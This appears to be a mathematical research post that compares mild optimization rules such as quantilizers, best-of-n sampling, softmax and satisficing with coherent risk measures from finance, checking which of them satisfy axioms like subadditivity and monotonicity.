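A reader of the post pointed out that the zero bound holds for any rule that returns an option. If no option has a positive value, neither does the one the rule returns. The bound also holds for rules that return a distribution, because an average of values that aren't positive can't be positive. It is a restriction only on functions such as risk measures, which assign numbers to payoffs without selecting anything.

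The list can be cut further, to the scale axiom and subadditivity. *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2001) connects risk measures with Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities. In that theory, an upper prevision is roughly the lowest price at which a person would sell an uncertain payoff. If the person has a price for every payoff in a linear space, the prices are coherent exactly when they obey the scale axiom and subadditivity and no price exceeds the most its payoff could yield. A selection rule meets the last condition automatically, because its score can't exceed the value of the best option.

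The shift axiom is unnecessary because subadditivity implies it. If every option is worth m, any rule scores m, so subadditivity gives Q(f + m) ≤ Q(f) + m. Applying the same step to f + m and the constant −m gives Q(f) ≤ Q(f + m) − m, and the two inequalities together are the shift axiom. The argument doesn't use the scale axiom, so every rule that breaks the shift axiom also breaks subadditivity. One example is the satisficer with threshold 2, which scored 11.5 instead of 12.5 after every option gained 10 points.

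The scale axiom is not redundant in this way. Consider a rule that mixes the reference distribution with the best option to raise its score as far above the average as it can, up to a limit of 1 point. On options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5, it scores 2.5. If all values double, the average is 3 and the rule scores 4, but the axiom requires 5. The rule is still subadditive. The average of f + g is the sum of the two averages, and the largest possible gain over the average on f + g is at most the sum of the largest possible gains on f and g. That bound still holds when each gain is capped at 1.

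All of this assumes that we know the score on every possible objective, but someone testing a black box knows the scores only for a list of objectives. Pelessoni and Vicig observe that no simple system of axioms seems to characterize coherence on an arbitrary list. For example, take three options and a rule that tosses a coin and returns either the best or the worst. Suppose the tested objectives give the options 1, 1 and 0, then 0, 1 and 1, then 1, 0 and 1. The rule scores 1/2 on each. None of these objectives is a multiple of another, a shifted copy of another or the sum of the other two, so the scores don't visibly break any axiom. But the three objectives add up to 2 at every option, so their expected values add up to 2 under any distribution. The scores add up to only 1.5, so no set C can produce them.

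Their version of the representation theorem gives a complete test for such a list. For each objective on the list, we search for a distribution under which that objective's expected value equals its score and every other listed objective's expected value is no higher than its own score. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. If every search succeeds, the mixtures of the distributions found form a suitable C. If any search fails, no C fits the scores.

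The reader who commented on the zero bound also wondered about rules that obey the axioms only approximately, perhaps because of rounding errors. An approximate theorem does hold if the errors have a fixed limit δ. Suppose Q(f + g) never exceeds Q(f) + Q(g) by more than δ, and Q(2f) never differs from 2Q(f) by more than δ. Double f again and again, and let

L(f) = the limit of Q(2^k f)/2^k as k grows.

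The first two terms differ by at most δ/2, the second and third by at most δ/4, and so on, so the limit exists and lies within δ of Q(f). Dividing by 2^k shrinks the error in subadditivity to zero, so L is exactly subadditive. It also satisfies L(2f) = 2L(f), and a short convexity argument extends this to all other multiples. L is therefore the largest expected value over some fixed set C, and the rule's score is always within δ of it. This approximation helps only when the options differ by much more than δ, since L describes how the rule behaves when the stakes are very large.

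### Deterministic rules on a finite set

If the option set is finite, the axioms leave very little room for deterministic rules, the only kind Appel considered. There has to be a fixed menu M of options such that, for every objective,

Q(f) = max over x in M of f(x).

The rule does exactly as well as a full maximizer that has never heard of the options outside the menu.

To prove this, take an objective f that gives every option a different value, and let x be the option that the rule returns. If f changes very slightly, the score can change only slightly, because Q is continuous, and it must still be the value of some option. Since the other options' values are all some distance away, the score must still be the value of x. So Q(g) = g(x) for every g close enough to f, and the only supporting hyperplane at f has weight 1 on x and 0 on everything else. The distribution that always returns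 x therefore belongs to C.

Let M contain every option for which this is true. Then Q(f) is the value of an option in M, and no option in M is worth more, because Q(f) is the maximum over C. This proves the formula for objectives without ties. It also holds for objectives with ties, because a tiny change to f removes them and both sides of the formula are continuous.

The rule that returns the second-best of three options shows how restrictive this is. Each option is second-best under some objective, so the menu would have to contain all three, and the rule would have to be a full maximizer. Since it isn't one, this also shows that it breaks an axiom.

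A fixed menu is a poor form of restraint because the optimizer still maximizes the rating over the options that remain. In the first section's example of 100 plans, the plan rated 100 is really worth −100. The optimizer always chooses that plan if it is on the menu, and otherwise does well by choosing the highest-rated plan that is. But someone has to draw up the menu before seeing the ratings, and anyone who already knows which plan to leave out could just forbid it.

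One reader of Appel's post was uneasy that quantilization depends on randomness and would have preferred another method of mild optimization. On a finite option set, the only non-random method the four axioms allow is a fixed menu. The converse half of the theorem says that every closed convex set C gives a score that obeys the axioms, but some of these scores can't come from a deterministic rule. For example, if two options are worth 0 and 1 and C contains only the even mixture, the score is 1/2, which is not the value of either option.

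If the options are instead the numbers from 0 to 1 and every objective f is continuous, then f equals its average over the interval at some point, because that average lies between its lowest and highest values. A rule that returns such a point obeys all four axioms without randomness, and its C contains only the uniform distribution. The same construction works for any C, because the largest expected value of f over C also lies between the lowest and highest values of f.

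Farnum and Whitley (1978) proved in *Functionals on Real C(S)* that a deterministic rule can match a distribution's expected value for every continuous objective if and only if the distribution's support lies in a connected set, meaning a set that doesn't split into separate pieces. If no connected set contains the support, the space can be split into two separate pieces that each have some of the probability. An objective worth 1 on one piece and 0 on the other then has an expected value strictly between 0 and 1, which no single point can match. In a finite set, the only connected sets are single options, so a rule can match a distribution only if the distribution always returns the same option, which agrees with the menu result.

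The construction also depends on the objective being a single real number. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gleason-Kahane-Żelazko theorem* states that if a linear functional on complex-valued functions always equals some value of the function it is applied to, it must give the value at one fixed point. For example, if a function runs once around a circle at constant speed as x goes from 0 to 1, its average is the centre of the circle, which it never reaches. A complex number is a pair of real numbers, so a single point can reproduce the average of one real objective but not, in general, of two at once. For a mild optimizer, the second objective that matters is the true one, so a point that matches the average of the objective being optimized may not match the average of the true objective.

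### Equal scores, different choices

Randomized rules can also have the same score but make very different choices. On the options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, a rule that returns the 3 with probability 5/6 and the 0 with probability 1/6 scores 2.5, just like the quantilizer with q = 1/2. An option's density ratio is its probability under the rule divided by its probability under the reference distribution ν. This ratio is never more than 2 for the quantilizer, but it is about 3.33 for the top option under the other rule.

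A different rule can match the quantilizer's score on every objective f. The quantilizer's score always lies between the lowest and highest values of f, so some mixture of the worst and best options has the same expected value. The imitator is the rule that always returns this mixture. It has the same Q as the quantilizer, so it obeys the same axioms with the same set C. The table compares the two rules on the 100 plans.

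| Rule | Score | Probability of the plan rated 100 | Density ratio of that plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 75.5 | 0.02 | 2 | 71.5 |
| Imitator | 75.5 | 0.75 | 75 | −75.0 |

The imitator chooses the bad plan three times out of four. As the number of plans increases, its density ratio grows without limit, while the quantilizer's stays at 2. No experiment that records only scores can distinguish the two, and even the weights from the proof are the same for both. If the best of the four options is worth 3.1 instead of 3, the imitator's score rises to 2.55, just as the quantilizer's does. The imitator returns that option far more than half the time, but its score rises so little because it now returns the option slightly less often, with probability 0.823 instead of 0.833.

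Appel informally summarizes a rule that obeys the axioms as "effectively just argmax but using a restricted set of probability distributions". This is correct for the rule's score, but the distribution that the rule returns need not belong to the restricted set. Appel also remarks that the theorem applies to every process resembling an optimizer, but qualifies this with "(not really)".

If we can see the distributions that a rule returns, and not just its scores, there is a stronger condition that does determine its behaviour. Write s(f) for the distribution that the rule returns for f, and require that for every pair of objectives f and g,

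the expected value of g under s(f) ≤ Q(g).

In other words, the rule never does worse on g than it would by reusing its answer for f. By the definition of C in the proof, every distribution the rule returns then belongs to C, and the rule maximizes over C. The imitator fails this condition. Let f have values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let g assign 1 to the top option and 0 to the others. The imitator's answer for f scores 5/6 under g, but its answer for g scores only 1/2.

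Any rule that meets this condition satisfies all four axioms, because its score on g is the largest expected value of g over the distributions it ever returns. The imitator satisfies all four axioms without meeting the condition, so the axioms are strictly weaker than requiring a rule to maximize over a fixed set.

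## Which limited optimizers satisfy all four axioms?

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling, which both have their own names in finance, satisfy all four axioms. They also meet a stronger condition: they never do worse on g than they would by reusing their answer for f. The distributions they return therefore belong to C, so C describes their choices as well as their scores.

### Quantilizers and expected shortfall

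A quantilizer's score is the average of f over the top fraction q of the reference distribution ν. This is the same tail average as expected shortfall, which a bank computes over its largest losses, with the sign changed. Royset calls this quantity the superquantile and lists conditional value-at-risk, average value-at-risk and tail value-at-risk as other names for it.

A quantilizer gives every option above the cutoff probability ν(x)/q, and the option at the cutoff gets whatever is left. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this remainder is also at most ν(x)/q, so no option's density ratio exceeds 1/q. (The quantilizer's guarantee about hidden costs rests on this cap.)

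The cap is all we need to describe C. Let C contain every distribution μ with

μ(x) ≤ ν(x)/q for every option x.

This set is closed and convex, and it doesn't depend on f. To see that the quantilizer maximizes over it, let s be the distribution the quantilizer returns and t the value of f at the cutoff. For any μ in C,

E_s[f] − E_μ[f] = the sum over x of (s(x) − μ(x))(f(x) − t).

Subtracting t doesn't change the sum, because the probabilities in s and in μ each add up to 1. If an option is worth more than t, s gives it the largest probability the cap allows, so both factors are at least zero. If it is worth less than t, s gives it zero probability, so neither factor is positive. No term in the sum is negative, so no member of C does better than s.

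The first section's example of four equally likely options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 is consistent with this. At q = 1/2, the cap on each option's probability is 1/2, so the best choice gives probability 1/2 to the option worth 3 and 1/2 to the option worth 2. At q = 0.3, the cap is 5/6, so the best choice gives 5/6 to the option worth 3 and the remaining 1/6 to the option worth 2.

At q = 1/4 the cap reaches 1, so C contains every distribution and the quantilizer is a full maximizer. When there are few options, a small q therefore doesn't restrain the optimizer. At q = 1, C contains only ν.

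### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n satisfies all four axioms. In any set of n draws, the draw with the highest f + g has an f no higher than the maximum f and a g no higher than the maximum g, so the maximum of the sum is at most the sum of the maxima. This holds for every set of draws, so it also holds on average, which gives subadditivity. The other three axioms hold for every set of draws too. So does the stronger condition, because the draw with the highest f never has a higher g than the draw with the highest g.

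This argument works for any rule that makes a random shortlist without using the objective and then returns the best option on it, even if the draws are not independent. The fixed menu from the previous section is the case in which the shortlist never changes.

The set C for best-of-n has a simple description as well. It contains the distributions p for which

p(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − ν(A))^n for every set A of options.

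The right side is the probability that at least one of the n draws lands in A. The condition is necessary because an objective worth 1 on A and 0 elsewhere has this score. It is also sufficient, because we can build any objective by starting from its lowest value and adding steps that each raise all the options above some level by the same amount. Each step's expected value under p is at most its expected value under best-of-n, so summing the steps gives E_p[f] ≤ Q(f).

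With n = 2 and four equally likely options, the limits on total probability are 7/16 for any single option, 3/4 for any two and 15/16 for any three. Best-of-2 reaches all three limits at once, with probabilities of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

Since 1 − (1 − u)^n is at most nu, best-of-n makes no option more than n times as likely as it is under ν. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, and its C contains every distribution with a density ratio of at most n, so it scores at least as high as best-of-n on every objective. On the four options, the quantilizer with q = 1/2 scores 2.5 and best-of-2 scores 2.125. Best-of-n first exceeds 2.5 at n = 4, where the top option's density ratio is about 2.7, above the quantilizer's cap of 2.

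No rule that maximizes over a random shortlist can reproduce this quantilizer. If any two of the four options are worth 1 and the others 0, the quantilizer with q = 1/2 always returns one worth 1. A shortlist rule can match this for every pair only if its shortlist always contains at least three of the four options, so some option must be on the shortlist at least three quarters of the time. When only that option is worth 1, the shortlist rule returns it at least that often, but the quantilizer returns it only half the time.

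Running a quantilizer also requires knowing where the cutoff lies in ν as a whole, which is hard when ν is a distribution over, say, all possible answers to a question. A practical substitute is to draw 100 options from ν and return one of the ten best at random. For any given set of draws, this is a quantilizer with q = 1/10, so its score satisfies the axioms, and averaging over the draws preserves them. The cap still holds, because an option x appears 100ν(x) times on average and the rule returns each copy with probability at most 1/10, so it returns x with probability at most 10ν(x).

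The substitute therefore can't beat the exact quantilizer, but it comes close. If ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact quantilizer scores 0.95, a random choice from the top ten of 100 scores about 0.946, and best-of-10 scores about 0.909. All three have a cap of 10.

### The same rule in finance

In finance, best-of-n is a risk measure called MINVAR. *New Measures for Performance Evaluation* (Cherny and Madan, 2009) introduced four measures based on "stressed sampling" of an investment's possible cash flows. MINVAR takes n independent draws of the payoff and keeps the smallest. *Hedge Fund Performance* (Eberlein and Madan, 2009) applied MINVAR and three related measures to the monthly returns of several hundred hedge funds. There, a return is acceptable at a higher level if the expected minimum of more draws is still positive.

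MINVAR is named for the minimum of payoffs, which becomes a maximum when the sign is changed to give losses. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) uses losses and lists MINVAR as the expected maximum of n independent copies of the loss. Replacing the loss with f gives the expected score of best-of-n.

To compare the rules in more detail, rank the options from best to worst and let u be the fraction of ν that lies above a given position. A quantilizer gives weight 1/q to every position down to u = q and no weight below it. Best-of-n gives position u the weight

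n(1 − u)^(n − 1),

which is n at the very top and falls smoothly to zero at the bottom. For best-of-2 it is a straight line from 2 down to 0.

Although their shapes differ, the two rules are closely related, because best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random q. Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu (2023), in *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures*, prove that MINVAR is an average of expected shortfalls whose tail fraction follows a beta distribution. For n draws, the parameters are 2 and n − 1, so the mean fraction is 2/(n + 1).

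One can see why by looking at the runner-up. Suppose the second-best draw sits 7% of the way down the ranking. All we then know about the best draw is that it lies somewhere in the top 7%, and every part of that range is equally likely. So the rule has in effect quantilized with q = 0.07. The position of the second-best of n random draws follows exactly the beta distribution that Bielecki and colleagues found. (In a finite option set, each option takes up a stretch of the ranking as long as its probability, and the argument still works.)

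### Other ways of weighting the ranking

Any rule that picks q at random, without looking at f, and then quantilizes satisfies the axioms, because its score is an average of scores that satisfy them. Its weights never increase from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and any weighting with this property comes from a mixture of quantilizers. For example, a rule might return the best of four equally likely options with probability 0.4, the next with 0.3, then 0.2 and 0.1. We get the same probabilities by using q = 1/4 with probability 0.1, q = 1/2 with 0.2, q = 3/4 with 0.3 and q = 1 with 0.4.

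Risk measures of this kind are called spectral. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) note in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* that different authors have rediscovered them many times, for different reasons. They list discoverers from the economist Menahem Yaari in 1987 to the philosopher Lara Buchak in 2013.

The weights must not increase down the ranking. The rule that returns the second-best of three options violates this condition, because it puts no weight on the top third of the ranking and all of it on the middle third. It resembles Value at Risk, which also depends on a single position in a ranking, and the two violate subadditivity for the same reason.

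MAXVAR, another of Cherny and Madan's measures, corresponds to an optimizer whose worst result in n independent runs has the same distribution as a single draw from ν. The optimizer returns something from the top fraction u of the ranking with probability u^(1/n). It can do this by picking a uniform random number between 0 and 1, raising it to the power n, and going that fraction of the way down the ranking. The weights decrease down the ranking, so the optimizer satisfies all four axioms.

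The table applies these rules to the 100 plans from the first section, of which the plan rated 100 is really worth −100.

| Rule | Score | Probability of the plan rated 100 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAXVAR, n = 2 | 67.1 | 0.10 | 47.1 |
| Best-of-2 | 67.2 | 0.02 | 63.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 75.5 | 0.02 | 71.5 |
| Best-of-5 | 83.8 | 0.05 | 74.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/5 | 90.5 | 0.05 | 80.5 |

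MAXVAR and best-of-2 have almost the same score, but MAXVAR is five times as likely to choose the bad plan. This is because, as Eberlein and Madan describe, MINVAR's weights are bounded by the number of draws, while MAXVAR's weights grow without bound toward the top. As a mixture of quantilizers, MAXVAR with n = 2 draws from ν half the time, which keeps its score down. But one time in 20 it uses a q below 0.01, which on 100 plans means full maximization, compared with one time in 10,000 for best-of-2.

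A rule can satisfy all four axioms and have a modest score, yet still put a lot of probability on the highest-rated option. Whether a rule's score is coherent is separate from whether its density ratio has an upper limit.

### Kusuoka's theorem

The rules in the table use only each option's value and its probability under ν. In finance, this property is called law invariance. It means that two objectives with the same distribution of values under ν get the same score. For instance, if all options are equally likely, shuffling the values among them leaves the score unchanged.

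Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, found the general form of every coherent risk measure with this property. Write ES_q(f) for the quantilizer's score with fraction q, where q = 0 stands for the maximum. Then

Q(f) = the supremum over m in M of the average of ES_q(f) when q is drawn from m,

where M is a fixed set of probability distributions over q. (A supremum is a maximum that may only be approached.) A law-invariant optimizer that satisfies the axioms therefore scores as if it had a collection of randomized quantilizers and used the best one for each objective.

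The proof starts from the set C. By law invariance, if a rule could use the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four equally likely options in one order, it could use them in any order. The best order gives the largest probability to the best option, the next largest to the next best, and so on. So we only need to consider weightings that decrease from the best option to the worst, and each of these is a mixture of quantilizers. Kusuoka makes this argument for continuous distributions by approximating them with finer and finer finite divisions.

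The supremum is necessary because a rule may choose its mixture after seeing f. Suppose a rule can either quantilize with q = 1/2 or toss a fair coin between maximizing and drawing from ν. On options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, quantilizing gives 2.5 and the coin toss gives 2.25. On options worth 0, 0, 0 and 100, quantilizing gives 50 and the coin toss gives 62.5. A rule that always takes the better of the two satisfies the axioms, but no single mixture produces its scores.

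Kusuoka also gives the condition under which one mixture is enough. Whenever two objectives rank the options in the same order, the score on their sum must equal the sum of their scores. The rule in the example doesn't meet this condition. Its scores on the two objectives add up to 65, but its score on their sum, which makes the options worth 0, 1, 2 and 103, is 64.75.

The theorem assumes the Fatou property, the continuity condition from the previous section, and that the space is atomless, so no single option has positive probability. It also holds on a finite set of equally likely options, because we can permute them, but it can fail when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose two options have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the rule always returns the likelier one. Different objectives always have different distributions of values here, so the rule is trivially law-invariant, and it satisfies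 the axioms. If the less likely option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the rule scores 0. Every quantilizer scores at least the average under ν, which is 1/3, so the rule is not a mixture of quantilizers.

Law invariance also restricts what a designer can do. A fixed menu that leaves out one of 100 equally likely plans satisfies the four axioms but isn't law-invariant, because its score falls if the top rating moves to the forbidden plan. A designer who knows that some plan is dangerous can build this into a law-invariant optimizer only through f or ν. So Kusuoka's theorem covers optimizers whose designers have put everything they know about the options into the objective and the reference distribution. Within that class, and given the technical conditions, every coherent optimizer is built from quantilizers.

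### Which axioms single out the quantilizer?

This leaves many possible mixtures, but another theorem of Kusuoka's suggests a reason to choose a plain quantilizer with one fixed q. For any objective, the top-q cutoff is the value that a fraction q of ν reaches or exceeds. Among law-invariant rules that obey the axioms and always average at least this cutoff, the quantilizer has the lowest average on every objective, so it is the mildest.

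To see why, consider an objective worth 1 on a set with probability slightly above q and 0 elsewhere. Its cutoff is 1, so the rule has to score 1. A quantilizer whose fraction is larger than the set's probability would sometimes return an option worth 0, so the rule must include a mixture that uses only fractions no larger than that probability. As the probability shrinks towards q, this leaves a mixture of fractions that are all at most q. The same mixture is available for every other objective, and quantilizers with smaller fractions never score less than those with larger ones.

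Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, mention this result but don't accept it as a foundation for bank regulation, because it relies on Value at Risk, the counterpart of the cutoff. Recent international banking rules had replaced Value at Risk at the 1% level with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes as the standard measure of market risk, but nobody had derived expected shortfall from economic principles. To fill this gap, they propose four axioms, given here with their counterparts for an optimizer.

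| Axiom | For a bank | For an optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Larger losses never need less capital | Raising f never lowers the score |
| Law invariance | Capital depends only on the distribution of losses | The score depends only on the distribution of f under ν |
| Prudence | As approximations approach the true loss, the capital they require does not settle below the true requirement | As approximate objectives approach f, their scores do not settle below the score on f |
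| No reward for concentration | For some stress event, two positions that both have their largest losses in it need as much capital together as apart | For some set A of options, if two objectives both rank A above everything else, the score on their sum is the sum of their scores |

Expected shortfall with a fixed tail fraction is the only kind of risk measure that satisfies all four axioms, apart from the choice of unit. For a selection rule, the unit is fixed, because the rule must score 1 when every option is worth 1. The shift and scale axioms and subadditivity are not among the four, but they follow from them because expected shortfall satisfies them. *Distortion risk measures* (Amarante and Liebrich, 2024) later gave an alternative set of axioms for expected shortfall and connected it with this one.

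The last axiom is the most restrictive. Value at Risk satisfies the other three but fails this one. For the quantilizer, let A be a set with probability q under ν. If f and g both rank A at the top, then so does f + g. The quantilizer therefore returns the same distribution, ν restricted to A, for f, g and f + g, and its score for f + g is exactly the sum of its scores for f and g. This is true even if f and g rank the elements of A in opposite orders.

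Best-of-2 can score less on f + g than the total of its scores on f and g, even when the quantilizer's scores add up exactly. Let f give four equally likely options the values 0, 0, 2 and 3, and let g give them 0, 0, 3 and 2, so that A contains the last two options. The quantilizer with q = 1/2 scores 2.5 on each function and 5 on the sum. Best-of-2 scores 1.9375 on each, for a total of 3.875, but only 3.75 on the sum. It gains from the difference between 2 and 3 when it optimizes f or g alone, but in the sum both options are worth 5.

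Wang and Zitikis defend the axiom by imagining A as a financial crisis. If two positions both do their worst in a crisis, holding them together gives no protection then, so a regulator shouldn't reduce the capital requirement. This argument doesn't carry over to an optimizer. For an optimizer, the gap between the score on a sum and the sum of the scores is what is lost by making one choice serve two objectives, as with the flat that had to combine a short commute with a low rent. If two objectives agree about the best options, nobody is being careless, so there is no reason for a penalty.

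The axiom can still make sense for an optimizer, but it needs a different defence. It implies that rearranging the ratings within A, the top fraction, would not change what the rule does. This is sensible if the ratings are good enough to identify promising options but too unreliable to rank them. If the ratings within A are accurate, the rule discards useful information. With q = 1/2, a quantilizer on the 100 plans is as likely to return the plan rated 51 as the plan rated 99, even though the ratings of those two plans are exactly right.

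The axiom also requires the indifference to end abruptly at the edge of A. A designer whose trust in the ratings fades gradually towards the top has no obvious reason to want this, and might prefer a mixture of several fractions. Such a mixture also satisfies the four axioms for coherent scores, and its density ratio stays bounded as long as no fraction is too close to zero.

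## Which axioms do softmax and satisficing break?

Softmax, which Appel set as an exercise, and satisficing with a fixed threshold both break the scale axiom, subadditivity and monotonicity. Breaking monotonicity means that improving some of the options can lower the rule's score. Satisficing also breaks the shift axiom. The table compares both rules with the quantilizer and with the counterpart of Value at Risk, a rule that returns the option at the quantilizer's cutoff.

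| Axiom | Softmax | Satisficing, fixed threshold | Option at the cutoff | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subadditivity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zero bound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Softmax

Adding m to every option's value multiplies all the softmax weights by the same factor, exp(βm). The probabilities stay the same and the score rises by m, so softmax satisfies the shift axiom.

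Multiplying the objective by a constant changes softmax's probabilities. Take two equally likely options worth 0 and 1, with β = 1. Softmax returns the better one with probability 0.731 and scores 0.731. If both values double, the probability rises to 0.881 and the score to 1.762, but the scale axiom requires 1.462. Since doubling f is the same as adding f to itself, this example also breaks subadditivity.

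The failure of monotonicity is more surprising. If the options are worth 0 and 10, softmax almost never returns the first one and scores 10.00. Raising the first option to 9 makes it a serious competitor, and the score falls to 9.73. In general, a small improvement to option x changes the score at the rate

p(x)·(1 + β(f(x) − Q(f))),

where p(x) is the probability that softmax returns x. This rate is negative whenever x is worth less than the current score by more than 1/β. The loss can be large if there are many mediocre options. With one option worth 10 and twenty worth 0, all equally likely, softmax scores 9.99. If the twenty improve to 8, it scores only 8.54.

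The score isn't convex either. The objective (0, 10) is halfway between (−9, 10) and (9, 10), which score 10.00 and 9.73. If the score were convex, (0, 10) would score at most their average, 9.87, but it scores 10.00. No rule that breaks monotonicity can have a convex score. If a convex score falls as one option improves, it must keep rising as that option gets worse, until it exceeds the value of the best option, which is impossible.

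A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proposed letting a rule return a distribution, and guessed that such rules should still satisfy subadditivity. Softmax is a counterexample, but quantilizers and best-of-n do satisfy subadditivity, so whether a rule randomizes doesn't determine whether it satisfies the axiom.

Softmax's violations have a fixed limit. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a bound which implies that softmax scores at most log(n)/β below the maximum for a single choice among n equally likely options. A maximizer's score is subadditive, so the softmax score on f + g can exceed the sum of the separate scores by at most 2·log(n)/β. Softmax therefore meets the conditions of the approximate theorem discussed earlier, and the coherent score that approximates it is the maximizer's. With 100 options and β = 1, softmax scores at most 4.6 points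 below the maximum, whether the ratings go up to 100 or to a million.

### The same failure in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, found this failure long before Appel's post. Many of their methods estimate how much each action is worth in each state. Value iteration, a planning method, updates each estimate by adding the immediate reward to the next state's value multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1. To get that value, it reduces the estimates for the actions available in the next state to a single number, usually the highest.

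Value iteration may not settle on a unique answer if it uses the softmax score instead. It is certain to settle on one if the summary is a non-expansion, meaning that changing every estimate by at most ε changes the summary by at most ε. Each round then brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least the factor γ. Michael Littman showed in a 1996 thesis that the softmax score is not a non-expansion. For example, (0, 10) and (4.5, 5.5) differ by 4.5 at each option, but with β = 1 their scores, 10.00 and 5.23, differ by 4.77.

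A score Q that obeys the shift axiom is a non-expansion if and only if it is monotone. The proof of Appel's theorem above shows that monotonicity implies non-expansion. For the converse, suppose Q is a non-expansion, and g is at least f everywhere and never more than d above it. Then g − d/2 is within d/2 of f at every option. By the shift axiom and non-expansion, Q(g) − d/2 ≥ Q(f) − d/2, so Q(g) ≥ Q(f). Littman's result is therefore equivalent to the failure of monotonicity.

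In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) built a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 in which value iteration with softmax has two fixed points for some values of β. At β = 16.55, SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, moved back and forth between the two without converging. They also ran value iteration with softmax on 200 randomly generated problems. It failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on eight and had more than one fixed point on three.

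Their replacement, mellowmax, is

(1/ω)·log(the average of exp(ωf(x)) over the options),

where ω plays the role of β. Mellowmax is a non-expansion, and it finished on all 200 problems. With ω = 1, it gives 9.31 for (0, 10) and 9.62 for (9, 10), so improving the first option now helps. It is also convex. (Up to a constant factor in the penalty, mellowmax is what softmax attains after paying a penalty for departing from ν.)

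Mellowmax gives only a number, so Asadi and Littman also had to specify how the agent acts. Their agent uses softmax, but adjusts β in each state until the expected value equals mellowmax. In the example, β is 0.26 for (0, 10) and 0.49 for (9, 10). Softmax can therefore have a monotone and convex score if β depends on the objective. This version still breaks the scale axiom, since doubling the values from (0, 1) to (0, 2) more than doubles mellowmax, from 0.62 to 1.43.

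Other methods avoid the problem without mellowmax. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that value iteration with softmax converges to the optimal values if β grows without limit, although in that limit the agent is no longer a mild optimizer. Another option is to use softmax only to choose actions and not in the update, as in the version of Q-learning analysed in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026).

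Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, replaced the maximum with softmax in the update of a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. They tested it on six Atari games, using the best of three values of β for each game. Softmax beat the maximum on all six, and on Asterix the average score rose from 197 to 8,868. They also proved that the estimates stay within a bounded distance of the optimal values even when they don't converge.

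Part of the explanation is that taking the maximum of noisy estimates favors overestimated actions, and softmax reduces this bias. This is the familiar argument for mild optimization, and it suggests a rule can be useful despite breaking monotonicity. But Song and colleagues used softmax only to calculate the estimates. Their agents chose the highest-rated action, except for occasional random choices, so the experiment doesn't test softmax as a way of choosing actions.

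### Satisficing

Suppose a satisficer always searches in the same order and returns the first option worth at least 1, or the best option if none qualifies. The table lists two options in search order and shows how the rule breaks four axioms.

| Axiom | Objective | Score | Changed objective | Score | What the axiom requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | (0, 10) | 10 | Add 1: (1, 11) | 1 | 11 |
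| Scale | (1, 10) | 1 | Halve: (0.5, 5) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Monotonicity | (0, 10) | 10 | Improve the first option: (1, 10) | 1 | At least 10 |
| Subadditivity | (1, 10) and (−5, 1) | 1 each | Add them: (−4, 11) | 11 | At most 2 |

In the last row, the search stops at the first option under one objective and at the second option under the other, each time with a score of exactly 1. Under the sum, the first option no longer qualifies, so the search continues to an option worth 11. The rule does much better on the combined objective because each separate search stopped as soon as it reached an option that was good enough.

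The satisficer in the first section, which draws at random from all the options that qualify, breaks monotonicity for the same reason. It scores 10 on (0, 10) but 5.5 on (1, 10).

These violations are not a problem for satisficing as Herbert Simon used it, to describe how people with limited time make decisions. Stopping at an option worth 1 when the next is worth 10 makes sense if looking further takes a lot of time or effort. The objective f doesn't include that time or effort, so applying the axioms to the rule assumes that searching takes none.

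### Numbers in the objective's own units

Softmax and satisficing each have a parameter that depends on the units of the objective. If f is measured in points, the satisficing threshold is also in points, and softmax's β has units of 1/points. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post, describes any measure that depends on a utility function's arbitrary zero and unit as very questionable. It also notes that multiplying a utility function by a constant greater than 1 makes softmax concentrate more sharply on the best options.

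The table shows how each rule's average true value changes when someone rescales the ratings without adjusting β or the threshold. It uses the 100 plans from the first section, where the bad plan, worth −100, is ranked at the top. True values stay in the original points.

| Range of ratings | Softmax, β = 1 | Satisficing, threshold 81 | Quantilizer, q = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 | 55.5 | −100 | 80.5 |
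| 1 to 100 | −27.0 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| 10 to 1,000 | −100.0 | 52.3 | 80.5 |

Both rules fail, but larger ratings push them in opposite directions. When the ratings are small numbers, softmax barely distinguishes between the plans, while the satisficer finds none good enough and falls back on the top-rated one. When the ratings are large numbers, softmax is almost a maximizer, while the satisficer accepts 92 of the 100 plans.

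Satisficing no longer depends on the units of utility if a quantile replaces the fixed threshold. If "good enough" means being in the top fifth of ν, the rule that draws from the qualifying options is the quantilizer with q = 1/5, which satisfies all four axioms.

Making softmax independent of units does not make it monotone. If we set β to 10 divided by the gap between the best and worst options, the rule satisfies the shift and scale axioms. But if we add an option that is always worth 0 to the earlier example with twenty mediocre options, the gap stays at 10 and β stays at 1. Improving the twenty mediocre options from 0 to 8 then still lowers the score from 9.99 to 8.54.

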